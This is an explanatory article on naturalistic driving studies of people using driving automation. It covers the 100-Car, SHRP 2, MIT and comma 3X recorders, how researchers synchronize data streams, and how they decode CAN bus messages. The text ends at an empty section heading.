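# Naturalistic Driving Studies of People and Driving Automation: In-Car Cameras, CAN Logs and What They Show

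## What is a naturalistic driving study, and why use one to study driving automation?

A naturalistic driving study records people's everyday driving in instrumented cars, with no experimenter present and no set tasks. Researchers install cameras that film the driver and the road, instruments that log the car's speed and movements, and usually a link to the car's internal network. The drivers then commute and run errands as usual for weeks, months or years. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute developed the method in the early 2000s to learn what happens in the seconds before a crash. Since the mid-2010s it has also been the main way to observe how people use cars that steer and control their own speed.

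In *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017) call a driving study naturalistic when no strict experimental design constrains the driving and the recording lasts from several days to several years. They contrast such studies with on-road experiments in similarly equipped cars, where a researcher rides along and tells the driver what to do and when.

Researchers disagree about which studies count as naturalistic. *An FPGA-Based Neuro-Fuzzy Sensor for Personalized Driving Assistance*, an engineering paper on driving styles, classes studies in dedicated research cars as non-naturalistic, because people may drive a borrowed car differently from their own. Fridman and colleagues, by contrast, lend university-owned cars to some participants for a month and call the study naturalistic. The term is even looser in NEUTC's *A Naturalistic Study of Driver Attention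 and Response to Vulnerable Road Users*, a University of Massachusetts project that ended in 2026, in which 24 people drove a fixed route twice while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. That is an on-road experiment, and its results are weak evidence of how the same people drive to work.

### What the other methods see and miss

Police reports and crash databases cover far more serious crashes than any instrumented fleet will record, but investigators have to reconstruct each event afterwards. Dingus, Antin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* that such sources cannot give accurate information about the seconds before a crash. A driver may be in shock, may not remember, or may hide what happened for fear of prosecution, as Virginia Tech (2005) noted in its fact sheet on the first large naturalistic study. Many minor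 crashes also never reach the police. Virginia Tech's recordings suggested that, in cities and suburbs, people have over five times as many crashes as police reports show. Crash records leave out trips that ended safely, so researchers can't use them to work out how common a risky habit is among drivers who did not crash.

In a driving simulator, by contrast, researchers can put every participant through the same hazard and stage a collision without hurting anyone. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), for example, 16 people aged 19 to 31 drove a simulator at Purdue University with automation that the researchers had set to be 100% reliable. A prompt signalled when the automation was available, participants switched it on or off as they liked, and the researchers asked them how much they trusted it. This control lets researchers tie changes in trust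 to known events, but it also removes much of what matters on a real road, where the automation makes mistakes and the driver may be late for something. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which reports a simulator experiment on partly automated driving at Delft University of Technology, presents its results as preliminary evidence for its evaluation method, not as general findings about people and automation.

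A test track provides a real car and its physical forces, but not ordinary traffic. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai*, point out that the lack of ordinary traffic can bias the results. They add that recordings of passing traffic capture real conditions, but the drivers are anonymous, so researchers learn nothing about them as individuals.

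In an on-road test, a known driver drives in real traffic with an observer in the car. Everyone can follow the same route, so researchers can compare drivers, though they cannot control the weather or the other cars. According to *Naturalistic Driving*, a paper on assessing older drivers, these tests are also poor at capturing unusual, high-risk events. The observer probably changes drivers' behaviour too, since few people will text while an examiner is watching.

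Surveys reach many people cheaply but collect opinions. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey, paid for by the Italian brake maker Brembo, in which transport specialists ranked misuse of driver-assistance technology and distraction by in-car features above mechanical faults as risks to road safety. The results are a reason to observe how drivers use these systems, but they cannot replace that observation.

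The naturalistic method gains realism by giving up control. Drivers choose when and where they speed, use a phone or switch on an assistance system, so any comparison between conditions also involves different roads and moods. Crashes are rare even in large samples. People may also behave differently on camera. Virginia Tech judged that the equipment had little effect on driving after the first hour, and the recordings contain severe fatigue, impairment and aggressive driving, which people who felt watched would presumably have avoided. This is good evidence that many drivers forgot the cameras, but it cannot show that all of them did, because nobody has recordings of the same people driving without cameras.

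### The 100-Car study and SHRP 2

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study was the first instrumented-vehicle study whose main purpose was to collect pre-crash data from everyday driving. Its sponsors included the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Over about a year in Northern Virginia and around Washington, DC, 109 main drivers and 132 others who shared their cars drove roughly 2 million miles. The study collected almost 43,000 hours of data, with five channels of video in each car. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reports that 78 of the 100 vehicles were privately owned.

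*An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, describes the aim as understanding the causes of crashes well enough to refine crash-avoidance technology and estimate how many crashes it could prevent. The best-known result was that nearly 80 percent of the crashes involved driver inattention within the three seconds before the conflict began, compared with earlier estimates of around 25 percent. The new figure depends on broad definitions. In Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year*, inattention includes talking to a passenger and looking at the rear-view mirror, and a crash includes striking a kerb. The figure also doesn't show how much inattention raises the risk of a crash, because that depends on how often drivers are inattentive when nothing goes wrong.

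The sample was limited to one metropolitan area, with little rural driving and nobody under 18 or over 73. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a US research programme guided by the Transportation Research Board, ran a much larger study of the same kind between 2010 and 2013. Its teams worked in six states, around Seattle, Tampa, Buffalo, Durham in North Carolina, State College in Pennsylvania and Bloomington in Indiana. More than 3,500 volunteers aged 16 to 98 took part, most of them for one to two years. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) lists four camera views: the driver's face, the driver's hands, the road ahead and the road behind.

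The largest published mileage for SHRP 2 is more than 1.5 times the smallest. The National Academies field report gives 49,657,037 miles over 6,650,519 trips, which includes everything the recorders collected, whoever was driving. Only people who had signed a consent form could be in the study, but relatives, friends and technicians also drove the cars, so staff at Virginia Tech checked images of the driver's face from almost every trip file. They found that 5.51 million of the 6.48 million files they checked, or 85 percent, belonged to consented drivers (McClafferty, Perez and Hankey, 2015, *Identification of Consented Driver Trips in the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study*).

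Some sources give lower mileages alongside counts of these consented drivers and their trips. Dingus and colleagues report more than 32 million miles in their 2019 account of the study's methods. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) gives more than 34 million, and the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives approximately 35 million.

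Consent explains only part of the difference. If the discarded trips were of average length, removing 15 to 19 percent of all trips would have left 40 to 42 million miles. The total would fall to 35 million only if the discarded trips were about twice as long as the ones researchers kept. That is unlikely, since more than a fifth of the discarded files show no driver, often because the car was parked with its engine running. The rest of the difference probably comes from how analysts measured distance or from incomplete recordings they left out, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

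The choice of total affects any rate per mile. The same number of crashes gives a rate 55 percent higher over 32 million miles than over 49.7 million. One of the lower totals is the right kind of denominator for rates among the consented drivers.

The method also spread abroad. In Europe, Ford led the euroFOT project, which recorded about 1,000 vehicles over a year to measure how driver-assistance systems, such as speed control that keeps a gap to the car ahead, affected safety and fuel use. In China, Tongji University, General Motors and the Virginia Tech institute ran the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study from December 2012 to December 2015. Sixty drivers covered 161,055 km in five General Motors cars with SHRP 2 recorders. Zhu and colleagues used 2,100 stretches of ordinary, crash-free driving, in which one of these drivers was following another vehicle, to test five mathematical models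 of how people keep their distance.

### The levels of driving automation

The usual scale for driving automation comes from a standard by the engineering society SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale's six levels differ in how the system and the person divide the work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road.

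| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | At most warns, or acts for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both together | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises at all times and steps in whenever necessary, with or without an alert |
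| 3 | Conditional automation | Does the whole driving task in limited conditions | May stop watching the road, but must take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | High automation | Does the whole task in limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, while the system is driving |
| 5 | Full automation | Does the whole task wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

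The driver remains in charge from Level 0 to Level 2, even when they are not steering or using the pedals, as Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. From Level 3 upwards the system drives while it is on, and "automated vehicle" here refers only to those levels. Level 3 systems still rely on a person as backup and Level 4 systems do not, as SAE clarified in its 2021 revision. The levels describe features in use, so the same car can be at Level 0 on a side street and Level 2 on the motorway. They divide up the driving task but do not settle who is legally liable after a crash.

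People encounter driving automation in two situations that call for different research. In the first, a driver supervises a Level 2 system in their own car, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving, so researchers need a camera on the driver's face and a log of when the system was on. In the second, a person with no automation of their own shares the road with a vehicle that drives itself, perhaps following a driverless taxi or deciding whether to pull out in front of it. That person has had no training for the encounter and may not notice it is happening. Here researchers need a view of the road that shows both road users.

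### Why automation raised a different question

In manual driving, a lapse of attention can lead to a swerve or a late stop within seconds, so researchers on the earlier studies could search the recordings for sudden deceleration and examine the few seconds on either side. With partial automation, that search can miss the lapse. A Level 2 system usually keeps the car in its lane and maintains the gap to the vehicle ahead whether or not the driver is looking, so someone can read messages for half a minute without any hard braking. The danger comes when the system reaches its limits and the driver has to act at once. How ready the driver is then depends on habits formed over many hours in which nothing went wrong.

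Fridman and colleagues' central argument for their own study was that the older approach had left most of the recordings unanalysed, and that a window of seconds or even minutes around an event, such as a crash or near miss, is too short for understanding how people and automation work together. They wanted to look at whole trips to learn where drivers switch the system on, how long they leave it on, when control passes between driver and system, and where drivers look in between. Events still matter in this approach, because a long glance away from the road is not in itself a harm, and only crashes and near misses can connect such glances to danger.

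Long recordings also show how drivers learn to use a system, which a simulator session can hardly do. Over several months, a new owner explores what the system can and cannot handle and may come to trust it more or less, while the manufacturer changes the software. By the late 2010s these systems were already on sale, and in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project of NHTSA and the Virginia Tech institute, Rau, Russell and colleagues argued that clarifying the systems' potential benefits required studying how people use them in natural settings. Researchers still use the method, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines the moments when drivers take back control.

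## How is an ordinary car turned into a recording instrument?

In an instrumented car, a small computer records data from cameras, motion sensors and a GPS receiver. Researchers also connect it to the car's CAN bus, the internal wiring over which the car's electronic units broadcast data such as speed and steering angle. The equipment has to start without the driver's help, run for months without draining the battery, and be discreet enough that people forget about it. The MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology study is a good example because Fridman and colleagues published its design in unusual detail, down to the circuit boards and file formats.

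### The MIT study and its two groups of cars

By the 2019 revision of their paper, the team had been collecting data for 37 months from 122 drivers in 29 vehicles, who had covered 511,638 miles and produced 7.1 billion frames of video. Twenty-three of the vehicles were Tesla Model S and Model X cars, and the other six were pairs of Volvo S90s, Range Rover Evoques and Cadillac CT6s, so the fleet is weighted heavily towards Tesla's Autopilot.

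The cameras filming the driver's face recorded about 2.2 billion of the frames. At 30 frames a second, that is roughly 20,000 hours of video, which would take one person almost ten years to watch at 40 hours a week.

In the study's long-term arm, owners let the team install recorders in their own cars for more than a year, with notices on the windows to warn other occupants. In the shorter arm, people used an MIT-owned car as their main commuting vehicle for about four weeks. MIT checked these volunteers' driving and criminal records and accepted only people whose commute included certain highways. Staff trained them for about an hour and a half and took them on a highway drive of at least 30 minutes to try out the assistance systems.

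Researchers can use the owners' cars to study settled habits and how they change over the seasons, but these drivers chose their cars, and many presumably wanted the automation. With the loaned cars, researchers can watch a series of people use the same unfamiliar system in the same vehicle. But the loans last only a month, and the participants probably had more instruction than most buyers get.

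MIT (2025) reported that more than 25 organisations, including carmakers, suppliers and insurers, had joined the consortium behind the study since its founding in 2015. MIT AgeLab's *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (2026) describes a new paper that uses MIT's naturalistic recordings to try to predict transfers of control.

### Inside the RIDER logger

The team built its own recorder, RIDER (Real-time Intelligent Driving Environment Recording system). Its core is a Banana Pi Pro, a cheap single-board computer with one gigabyte of memory, connected to a solid-state drive of one or two terabytes. Installers put the unit in the trunk, where passengers will not disturb it, and hide the cables under the interior trim.

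Each car has three or four ordinary webcams:

- **Face camera.** It shows where the driver is looking and whether the driver seems drowsy.
- **Body camera.** It films the driver's posture and arms, so researchers can see a hand leave the wheel or reach for a phone.
- **Road camera.** Mounted on the windshield, it captures the traffic and lane markings ahead. Researchers need this view to judge a glance, since looking down for two seconds is riskier behind a braking lorry than on an empty road.
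- **Instrument-cluster camera.** Only some cars have this one. It films the display behind the steering wheel, because some of the information shown there does not appear in the CAN messages that RIDER can record.

Fridman and colleagues mistakenly describe the 720p video as "2.1 megapixels". A 720p frame measures 1280 by 720 pixels, or about 0.92 megapixels, while 2.1 megapixels matches 1080p video, at 1920 by 1080. The difference matters for measuring eye movements, because a 720p frame has fewer than half as many pixels to cover the driver's face.

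Even at this size, uncompressed video would be too large to keep. One stream, at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second, produces about 83 megabytes per second, and three streams would fill a one-terabyte drive in 67 minutes. The Banana Pi is not powerful enough to compress more than one such stream, so the team chose the Logitech C920, a webcam that compresses the video itself. The computer then does little except write files, and one unit can support up to six cameras. The drawback is that compression discards some detail, which better software cannot recover later.

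Power and CAN data both come from the car's diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use to read fault codes. RIDER draws up to 8 watts while recording. If it ran all the time, it would empty a typical car battery, which holds about 600 watt-hours, in roughly three days. The team therefore designed a power board that switches the recorder on and off with the car:

1. While the car is parked, a microcontroller (a very small, simple computer) keeps the rest of the system disconnected. The unit then draws less than a tenth of a watt, which the same battery could supply for months.
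2. When the driver starts the car, its electronic units begin broadcasting on the CAN bus. A chip on the power board detects one particular message and wakes the microcontroller.
3. The microcontroller connects the power. The Banana Pi boots, creates a folder for the trip and starts recording.
4. When the driver switches the car off, the message stops. The microcontroller then signals the computer to close its files and shut down, and cuts the power 60 seconds later.

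The orderly shutdown protects the recording of the trip that has just ended, which a sudden loss of power could corrupt. RIDER cannot record until its computer has booted, so the first moments of each trip, which may include reversing out of a parking space, are probably missing.

A device wired to the CAN bus could send messages as well as receive them, and some messages operate the car. The team disabled all transmission and put the connection into a listen-only mode, in which RIDER does not even send the acknowledgements that units on the network normally exchange. RIDER stores the messages in raw form, so researchers can keep messages they cannot yet decode.

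RIDER also has a cellular connection, which it uses only to send short, encrypted status reports with trip times, GPS position, power use, temperature and free drive space. Engineers use the reports to spot a failing unit or a nearly full drive, but someone has to go to the car to swap the drive. The reports contain no images, so they would probably not reveal that a camera had slipped and was filming the ceiling.

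### Putting every stream on one clock

To interpret a glance, researchers need to know what the car was doing and what was happening on the road at the same instant. A car at 108 km/h (67 mph) travels 30 metres in a second, or 1 metre between frames of a camera filming 30 frames a second. If the face video were stamped one second late, a driver who looked up and then braked could appear to have braked first.

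In *Automated Synchronization of Driving Data Using Vibration and Steering Events*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2015) argued that research on moment-to-moment attention can tolerate a synchronization error of at most 100 milliseconds, the time a car at highway speed takes to travel about 3 metres. Blinks and quick eye movements often last less than 100 milliseconds.

RIDER avoids most of the problem by using a single clock. At start-up, the Banana Pi sets its time from a dedicated clock chip, and the recording software stamps every video frame, CAN message and GPS reading with the time in microseconds.

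The chip is accurate to 2 parts per million, so it can drift by about 0.17 seconds a day. This is more than the 100-millisecond limit, but it does little harm within a trip, because the drift moves all the streams together and amounts to only 7 milliseconds an hour, about a fifth of a frame. Drift matters more when researchers compare the recording with something outside the car, such as a phone company's log or a traffic signal's timing record. An uncorrected clock could be 5 seconds off after a month.

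Once staff have copied a trip to the server, software lines up the videos at 30 frames a second and matches each frame to the CAN values closest to it in time. The merged file loses some detail. In the 2015 tests, the steering-wheel angle arrived 100 times a second, so a file with 30 rows a second would keep fewer than a third of the readings, though the raw log still has the rest. In poor light the cameras may drop to 15 frames a second, and the software then repeats frames to fill the gaps. At motorway speed, each repeated frame shows the road from about a metre behind the car's actual position.

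Recordings from separate devices have no common clock, but the 2015 paper describes a way to align them afterwards using physical events that different sensors register. A pothole jolts an accelerometer and shakes the video, and a turn of the steering wheel swings the road scene sideways. The team fitted a Mercedes with three webcams, an accelerometer, a microphone behind a rear tyre and a link to the CAN bus, and drove one route five times, for 37 to 68 minutes each time.

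For each pair of signals, $f$ and $g$, a program shifts one against the other in time and computes

$$\sum_i f[i]\,g[i+t]$$

for every shift $t$. The sum is largest when the jolts in one signal fall on top of the jolts in the other, and that value of $t$ is the estimated delay. To find the true alignment for comparison, the team filmed a millisecond clock with every camera and clapped at the start and end of each run.

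The average error in aligning the recordings was 13 milliseconds, or about 40 centimetres at 30 metres per second. Even when the recordings were correctly aligned, the program estimated average delays of 95 to 312 milliseconds, depending on the pair of sensors. The error fell to 13 milliseconds only when the team used each pair's average delay as a fixed correction, so the figure measures how consistent the method was in one car.

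Fridman and colleagues expected the steering correction to vary between vehicles, so researchers would have to recalculate it for a different car. The method also needed at least half an hour of driving, and would need more on smooth, straight highways, where people tend to use partial automation. The team recommended building a shared clock into the recorder wherever possible and using this method to check it.

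### Records about the trip, the driver and the car

The recordings are much more useful when researchers also know who was driving, in which car and under what conditions. MIT keeps these details in a database.

Each trip has an entry linked to a driver, a vehicle and a recorder. The entry lists which cameras were working and whether the driver used certain assistance features. Researchers can use it to find, for example, every trip on which a driver switched Autopilot on, without opening the video. Knowing who drove lets them compare the same person's driving with and without automation, which removes many of the differences between people from the comparison. It also lets them distinguish a car's main driver from a spouse who sometimes borrows it.

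The vehicle entry gives the car's make, model and manufacture date, and lists its technology. Without that list, a driver who never used lane-keeping assistance would look the same as one whose car did not have it. The installation dates distinguish weeks when nobody drove from weeks when the car had no recorder.

Fridman and colleagues mention that software updates constantly change what assistance systems can do, yet the main database tables they describe have no field for the software version, which is an important gap. If drivers began taking back control less often in June, the cause could be that they trusted the system more or that an update had improved it. Researchers could compare trip dates with the manufacturer's release dates, but cars do not all receive an update on the same day.

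Participants in the one-month arm also fill in three questionnaires. The first asks about their background, driving history and general trust in technology. The second follows the training session, and the third comes at the end of the month. The second and third share many questions, so researchers can measure how a month's use changed people's trust in the systems and understanding of them. They can also compare what drivers believe a system does with how they used it. A final interview of 30 to 60 minutes helps explain why a driver gave up on a feature, which is hard to see on video. The team asks nothing while participants have the car, since a question about trust halfway through might change how they drive.

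The SHRP 2 study collected more about its drivers. Its planners set aside two to three hours for tests of vision, reaction time, strength and memory, and questionnaires on sleep and risk-taking. Such tests can give misleading results. In one check for cognitive decline, participants drew a clock, and at least a tenth of the drawings in every age group suggested a possible problem. According to the National Academies field report, some younger participants may have had little experience of clock faces or not taken the test seriously.

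### The SHRP 2 unit and the comma 3X

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute designed the SHRP 2 recorder to capture crashes and near-crashes in thousands of cars. The comma 3X is a consumer device that drivers buy for themselves, and researchers now collect its recordings from volunteers. The table compares both with RIDER.

| | RIDER | SHRP 2 unit | comma 3X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Face, body and road, and the instrument cluster in some cars | Face, dashboard area and hands, road ahead, and rear and right side | Two facing the road, one facing the cabin |
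| Radar | None | Its own, on the front licence plate | None of its own |
| Sound | Microphones in the cameras | 30 seconds when the driver presses a button | Built-in microphones |
| Storage on board | 1 or 2 terabytes | Designed for 4 to 6 months of driving | About 4.5 hours of footage |
| Installation | By the research team | By technicians at six sites | By the owner, in 15 to 30 minutes |
| Controls the car | No | No | Yes, when running openpilot |

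The radar was the SHRP 2 unit's main advantage over a set of cameras. It measured the distance and closing speed of several vehicles at once, so researchers can calculate time to collision by dividing distance by closing speed. According to the National Academies' *Data to Be Collected*, the designers sent the readings to the main unit by Bluetooth so technicians would not have to run a cable from the engine bay into the cabin. The radar was the part most exposed to damage, and the project had to buy extra units.

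The recorder normally saved acceleration 10 times a second, or once every 3 metres at 30 metres per second. It also held readings taken 500 times a second in a running buffer, and saved them when it detected a crash. At the same speed, that is one reading every 6 centimetres.

Other sensors were cruder. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Data Acquisition System (DAS) and Installation*, a page for potential participants, acknowledged that the alcohol sensor could not show whether the alcohol it detected came from a drunk driver, a drunk passenger or hand sanitiser.

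The designers gave up picture quality to fit so much driving onto one storage drive. Smith, Wang and colleagues show that in a face view of 360 by 240 pixels, the face fills only about 60 by 60. They estimate that having people code the video costs hundreds of dollars a minute, but low resolution and compression make it hard for software to do the job. Virginia Tech partly compensated by running its lane-tracking and head-tracking programs inside the car, on the full-quality images, before compression. The unit did not store those images, however, so nobody can run a better head tracker on them later.

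The data also varied from car to car. The project accepted older vehicles to recruit enough young and elderly drivers, and engineers designed a separate network connection for models from 1996 to 2008. Of the 3,362 vehicles, 51 percent supplied detailed network data, 36 percent supplied little more than speed and accelerator position, and 13 percent supplied no network data.

Keeping such a fleet running took a lot of work. Technicians made 2,088 repairs, about one for every recorder the project bought. Two-thirds of the service requests sent to local teams were to replace a full or faulty drive. When an onboard program detected a possible crash, the unit sent a short clip over the phone network, and staff watched it because many of the alarms were false. If the crash was real, they could interview the driver while the memory was fresh. In more than a dozen cases, staff used the recorder's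 GPS positions to find a car whose driver had stopped responding, sometimes because the driver had moved away or sold the car.

Researchers avoid most of this work with the comma 3X because drivers buy and install it themselves. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 204.9 hours of driving from 173 people in 108 car models, a far wider variety than MIT's 29 vehicles. The device sits on the windshield, films the road and the cabin at 20 frames a second, and reads the CAN bus through a cable harness. It timestamps all of these streams with one clock, so the team did not need to align them afterwards. They also report which versions of the driving software the recordings cover.

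But they have little control over who takes part or for how long. In the 162-hour portion that Wang and colleagues use for testing, the median driver contributed about 25 minutes, and five of the 150 drivers account for almost a third of the hours. That is too little to follow how most of these drivers learn to use a system. The team collected no demographic information, so nobody can check whether older drivers behave differently. Another dataset of openpilot recordings, *DriveDNA* (2026), is similarly skewed towards one region and towards people who chose to install an aftermarket assistance system.

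A device on the windshield, such as the *comma 3X*, cannot film the instrument display, which faces the driver. The *comma 3X* holds about 4.5 hours of footage, according to its product page, so an owner who drives an hour a day would have to upload recordings at least every four days to keep them all. Its successor, the *comma four*, holds 10 hours.

The larger difference is that the recording device also runs the driving automation. People buy it to run openpilot, software that sends steering, accelerator and brake commands over the car's CAN bus, as the maker explains in *comma support*. In the same portion of BATON, 96 percent of the changes between manual and assisted driving involved openpilot's steering combined with the car's own adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. The results may therefore not apply to people who use the system their car came with.

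The comma 3X also monitors the driver whenever openpilot is on, to discourage distraction, whereas RIDER records without intervening. If drivers with a comma 3X keep their eyes on the road, researchers cannot easily tell whether this is the drivers' own habit or an effect of the device.

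## What does the car's internal network reveal, and what does it hide?

A camera can show that a driver looked down for three seconds, but usually not whether the car was steering itself at the time. Researchers usually get that from messages on the car's CAN bus. The format of these messages is public, but carmakers keep most of the meanings secret, so researchers have to work out for themselves what much of the recorded data means.

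### The parts of a CAN message

Bosch released CAN in 1986, when cars had so many electronic units that separate wires between them had become unwieldy. *SoK*, a review of CAN security by Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), describes a design in which the units share two wires and none controls the others. Any unit can start sending when the wires are idle, and all the others receive the message.

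Apart from a few control bits, a message in the usual format consists of:

1. A start bit, which is always 0.
2. An identifier of 11 bits, which allows 2,048 different values. It labels the kind of message, so one identifier might always accompany wheel speeds.
3. A length code, which gives the number of data bytes.
4. The data, from zero to eight bytes. Several signals usually share this space.
5. A checksum, which receivers use to detect transmission errors.
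6. Seven 1s, which mark the end.

The identifier also sets the message's priority. If two units start sending at the same moment, each sends its identifier bit by bit while monitoring the wires, on which a 0 overrides a 1. A unit that sends a 1 and reads a 0 stops and waits. Identifiers 291 and 293, for example, match in their first eight bits. In the ninth, 291 has a 0 and 293 has a 1, so message 291 goes through undamaged and 293 follows later. A recorder's timestamp therefore marks when a message arrived, which on a busy bus may be slightly later than when the unit was ready to send it.

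A CAN message does not include its sender's address. Each identifier typically belongs to one unit, so researchers can often infer the source, but any device on the bus can send any identifier. Trucks commonly add a protocol, J1939, that assigns source addresses. In a passenger car, researchers cannot tell from the identifier and data alone whether a steering command came from the factory system or from a device the owner plugged in, such as a comma 3X running openpilot.

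A CAN message contains no name or unit for its data. MIT's RIDER recorder saves each message as a row with the arrival time, identifier, length and data bytes. These rows accumulate quickly. The Kia Soul data in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), a paper on detecting forged messages, contain 952,101 messages from 1,904 seconds, or about 500 a second.

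### From bytes to a speed

Researchers need a decoding file, usually in a format called DBC, to turn the bytes into measurements. *CAN-D* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2020), a paper on decoding unknown messages, describes the properties that such a file gives for each signal. The table shows a hypothetical entry.

| Property | Hypothetical entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 291 | Picks out the messages that contain the signal |
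| Start and length | First bit, 16 bits long | Locates the signal in the data |
| Byte order | Larger part first | Puts the bytes in sequence |
| Sign | Positive numbers only | Settles whether a value can be negative |
| Scale and offset | 0.01 and 0 | Convert the stored integer to a measurement |
| Name and unit | Vehicle speed, km/h | Give the number a meaning |

Suppose a message with identifier 291 arrives and its data begin with the bytes 1A 2B. These are hexadecimal numbers, which count in sixteens and use the letters A to F for 10 to 15. The first byte is 1 × 16 + 10 = 26 and the second is 2 × 16 + 11 = 43. Each unit of the first byte is worth 256, so the two together make 26 × 256 + 43 = 6699. The speed is then

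$$\text{scale} \times \text{integer} + \text{offset} = 0.01 \times 6699 + 0 = 66.99\ \text{km/h}.$$

A mistake in any entry can produce a believable but wrong value. Reading the bytes in the opposite order gives 43 × 256 + 26 = 11034, or 110.34 km/h, a normal motorway speed. The error becomes obvious only as the speed changes. If the car speeds up by 0.01 km/h, the bytes change to 1A 2C and the misread speed jumps by 2.56 km/h. Verma and colleagues show similar sudden jumps in signals that they deliberately decoded with the wrong byte order or sign.

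Whether a signal can be negative matters for a measurement such as steering angle, which can be in either direction. The bytes FF 9C mean −100 if the signal can be negative and 65,436 if it cannot. With a scale of 0.1, the first is 10 degrees in one direction and the second is an impossible 6,543.6 degrees in the other.

### Recovering meanings that carmakers do not publish

Carmakers often keep their DBC files confidential, as *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) notes, and the definitions differ by make, model, year and even trim level. A carmaker that takes part in a study, as General Motors did in Shanghai, could in principle supply its own files. Other researchers have to work out what the signals mean by comparing them with something they already understand.

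The diagnostic port is one source of known values. Cars with combustion engines sold in the United States after 2007 must respond to standard queries, such as a request for the current speed, and the formulas for reading the responses are public. A researcher can request the speed repeatedly during a drive and look for an unknown signal that rises and falls with it. Both *ByCAN* (2024) and Verma and colleagues use this approach. However, the available queries vary by make, and electric cars do not have to support them. The standard readings also lack the detailed control signals needed to study automation.

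Researchers can also compare an unknown signal with GPS speed. If the signal reads 3000 when GPS shows 30.0 km/h and 6699 when GPS shows 67.0 km/h, the scale is the change in speed divided by the change in the signal, 37.0 / 3699, or about 0.01, and the offset is close to zero. Researchers first have to correct for the delay in the GPS readings. In *CANTraj*, a dataset that pairs CAN messages with GPS tracks, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPS readings lagged behind the bus by 0.7 seconds with one type of receiver and 0.2 seconds with another. In a car gaining 2 metres per second every second, a lag of 0.7 seconds makes the GPS speed about 5 km/h too low.

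An accelerometer or rotation sensor can help identify the signals for braking and turning in the same way. The easiest way to identify the signals for buttons and switches is to perform a known action. If someone presses the brake pedal ten times in a parked car, a bit that changes with each press is a good candidate for the brake signal.

Verma and colleagues automated much of this work. Their software first estimates where each signal starts and ends, then its byte order, then whether it can be negative, and finally compares it with diagnostic readings. On cars of ten makes, its average error was 81 percent lower than that of earlier methods. But in ordinary driving, the highest bits of a signal may never change. An engine seldom exceeds 5,000 revolutions per minute, for example, so the software may mistake the top bit of the engine-speed signal for unused space. A researcher can fix that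 by revving the engine in neutral, but cannot so easily make a temperature sensor cover its full range.

Researchers can avoid repeating the work by sharing their DBC files. One public library, *opendbc*, from comma.ai, the maker of the comma 3X, includes DBC files and software that uses them to read messages. Models of the same brand have much in common, so the project has combined a general file for each brand with smaller files for particular models. According to its package page, *opendbc* aims to control the steering, accelerator and brakes of every car since 2016 that has the necessary electronics, so signals useful for control are likely to get attention before signals that only a researcher would want.

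Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) found that opendbc covered only some of the cars in *OpenLKA*, their dataset on factory lane-keeping systems. They filled the gaps with files from public forums, files for similar or earlier models of the same make, and their own decoding work. BATON, the openpilot dataset, uses both opendbc and the OpenLKA files. This lets one set of signal names cover every car model in the dataset, but an error in a shared file could carry over from one dataset to the next.

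### Why researchers keep messages they cannot read

RIDER saves messages in raw form, so MIT's researchers can decode them long after the drive. If someone later works out which bit shows that the driver has pressed the lane-keeping button, the researchers can find those presses in older trips too. They can also correct decoding mistakes, which they couldn't do if RIDER had saved only a wrongly decoded speed.

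Raw messages take up little space compared with video. At 500 messages a second and no more than eight bytes each, they amount to at most about 14 megabytes an hour, plus the identifiers and times. Discarding them therefore saves little space and can permanently lose information. Comma devices make a full log with up to 100 readings a second and a compressed log with 10. For some CANTraj drives only the compressed log remains, and it may be missing pedal taps shorter than a tenth of a second.

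Messages that seem harmless can also reveal where someone drove. Speed gives the distance covered, and speed and steering together give the shape of the path. In a simple model of a car, the heading changes at a rate of

$$\frac{v}{L}\tan\!\left(\frac{\delta}{r}\right),$$

where $v$ is speed, $L$ is the distance between the axles, $\delta$ is the steering-wheel angle and $r$ is the steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels. For example, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles and a ratio of 15, moving at 10 metres per second with the steering wheel turned 90 degrees, completes a right-angle turn in about four seconds. A program can then look for a road with a matching turn at that distance.

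Wang and colleagues built a program that predicts a car's route from its speed and steering data, given a road map and the car's starting point and heading. They tested it on five-minute stretches by drivers whose data had not been used to build it, and counted a route as recovered if at least 80 percent of it lay within 50 metres of the predicted path. The program recovered 56 percent of the routes from speed alone and 87 percent from speed and steering. Rounding the steering angle to the nearest 10 degrees did little to prevent this. A stranger with an anonymous file may not know the starting point, but deleting GPS coordinates is weak protection for a driver whose home address is known and whose recording begins there.

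### Working out when the automation was on

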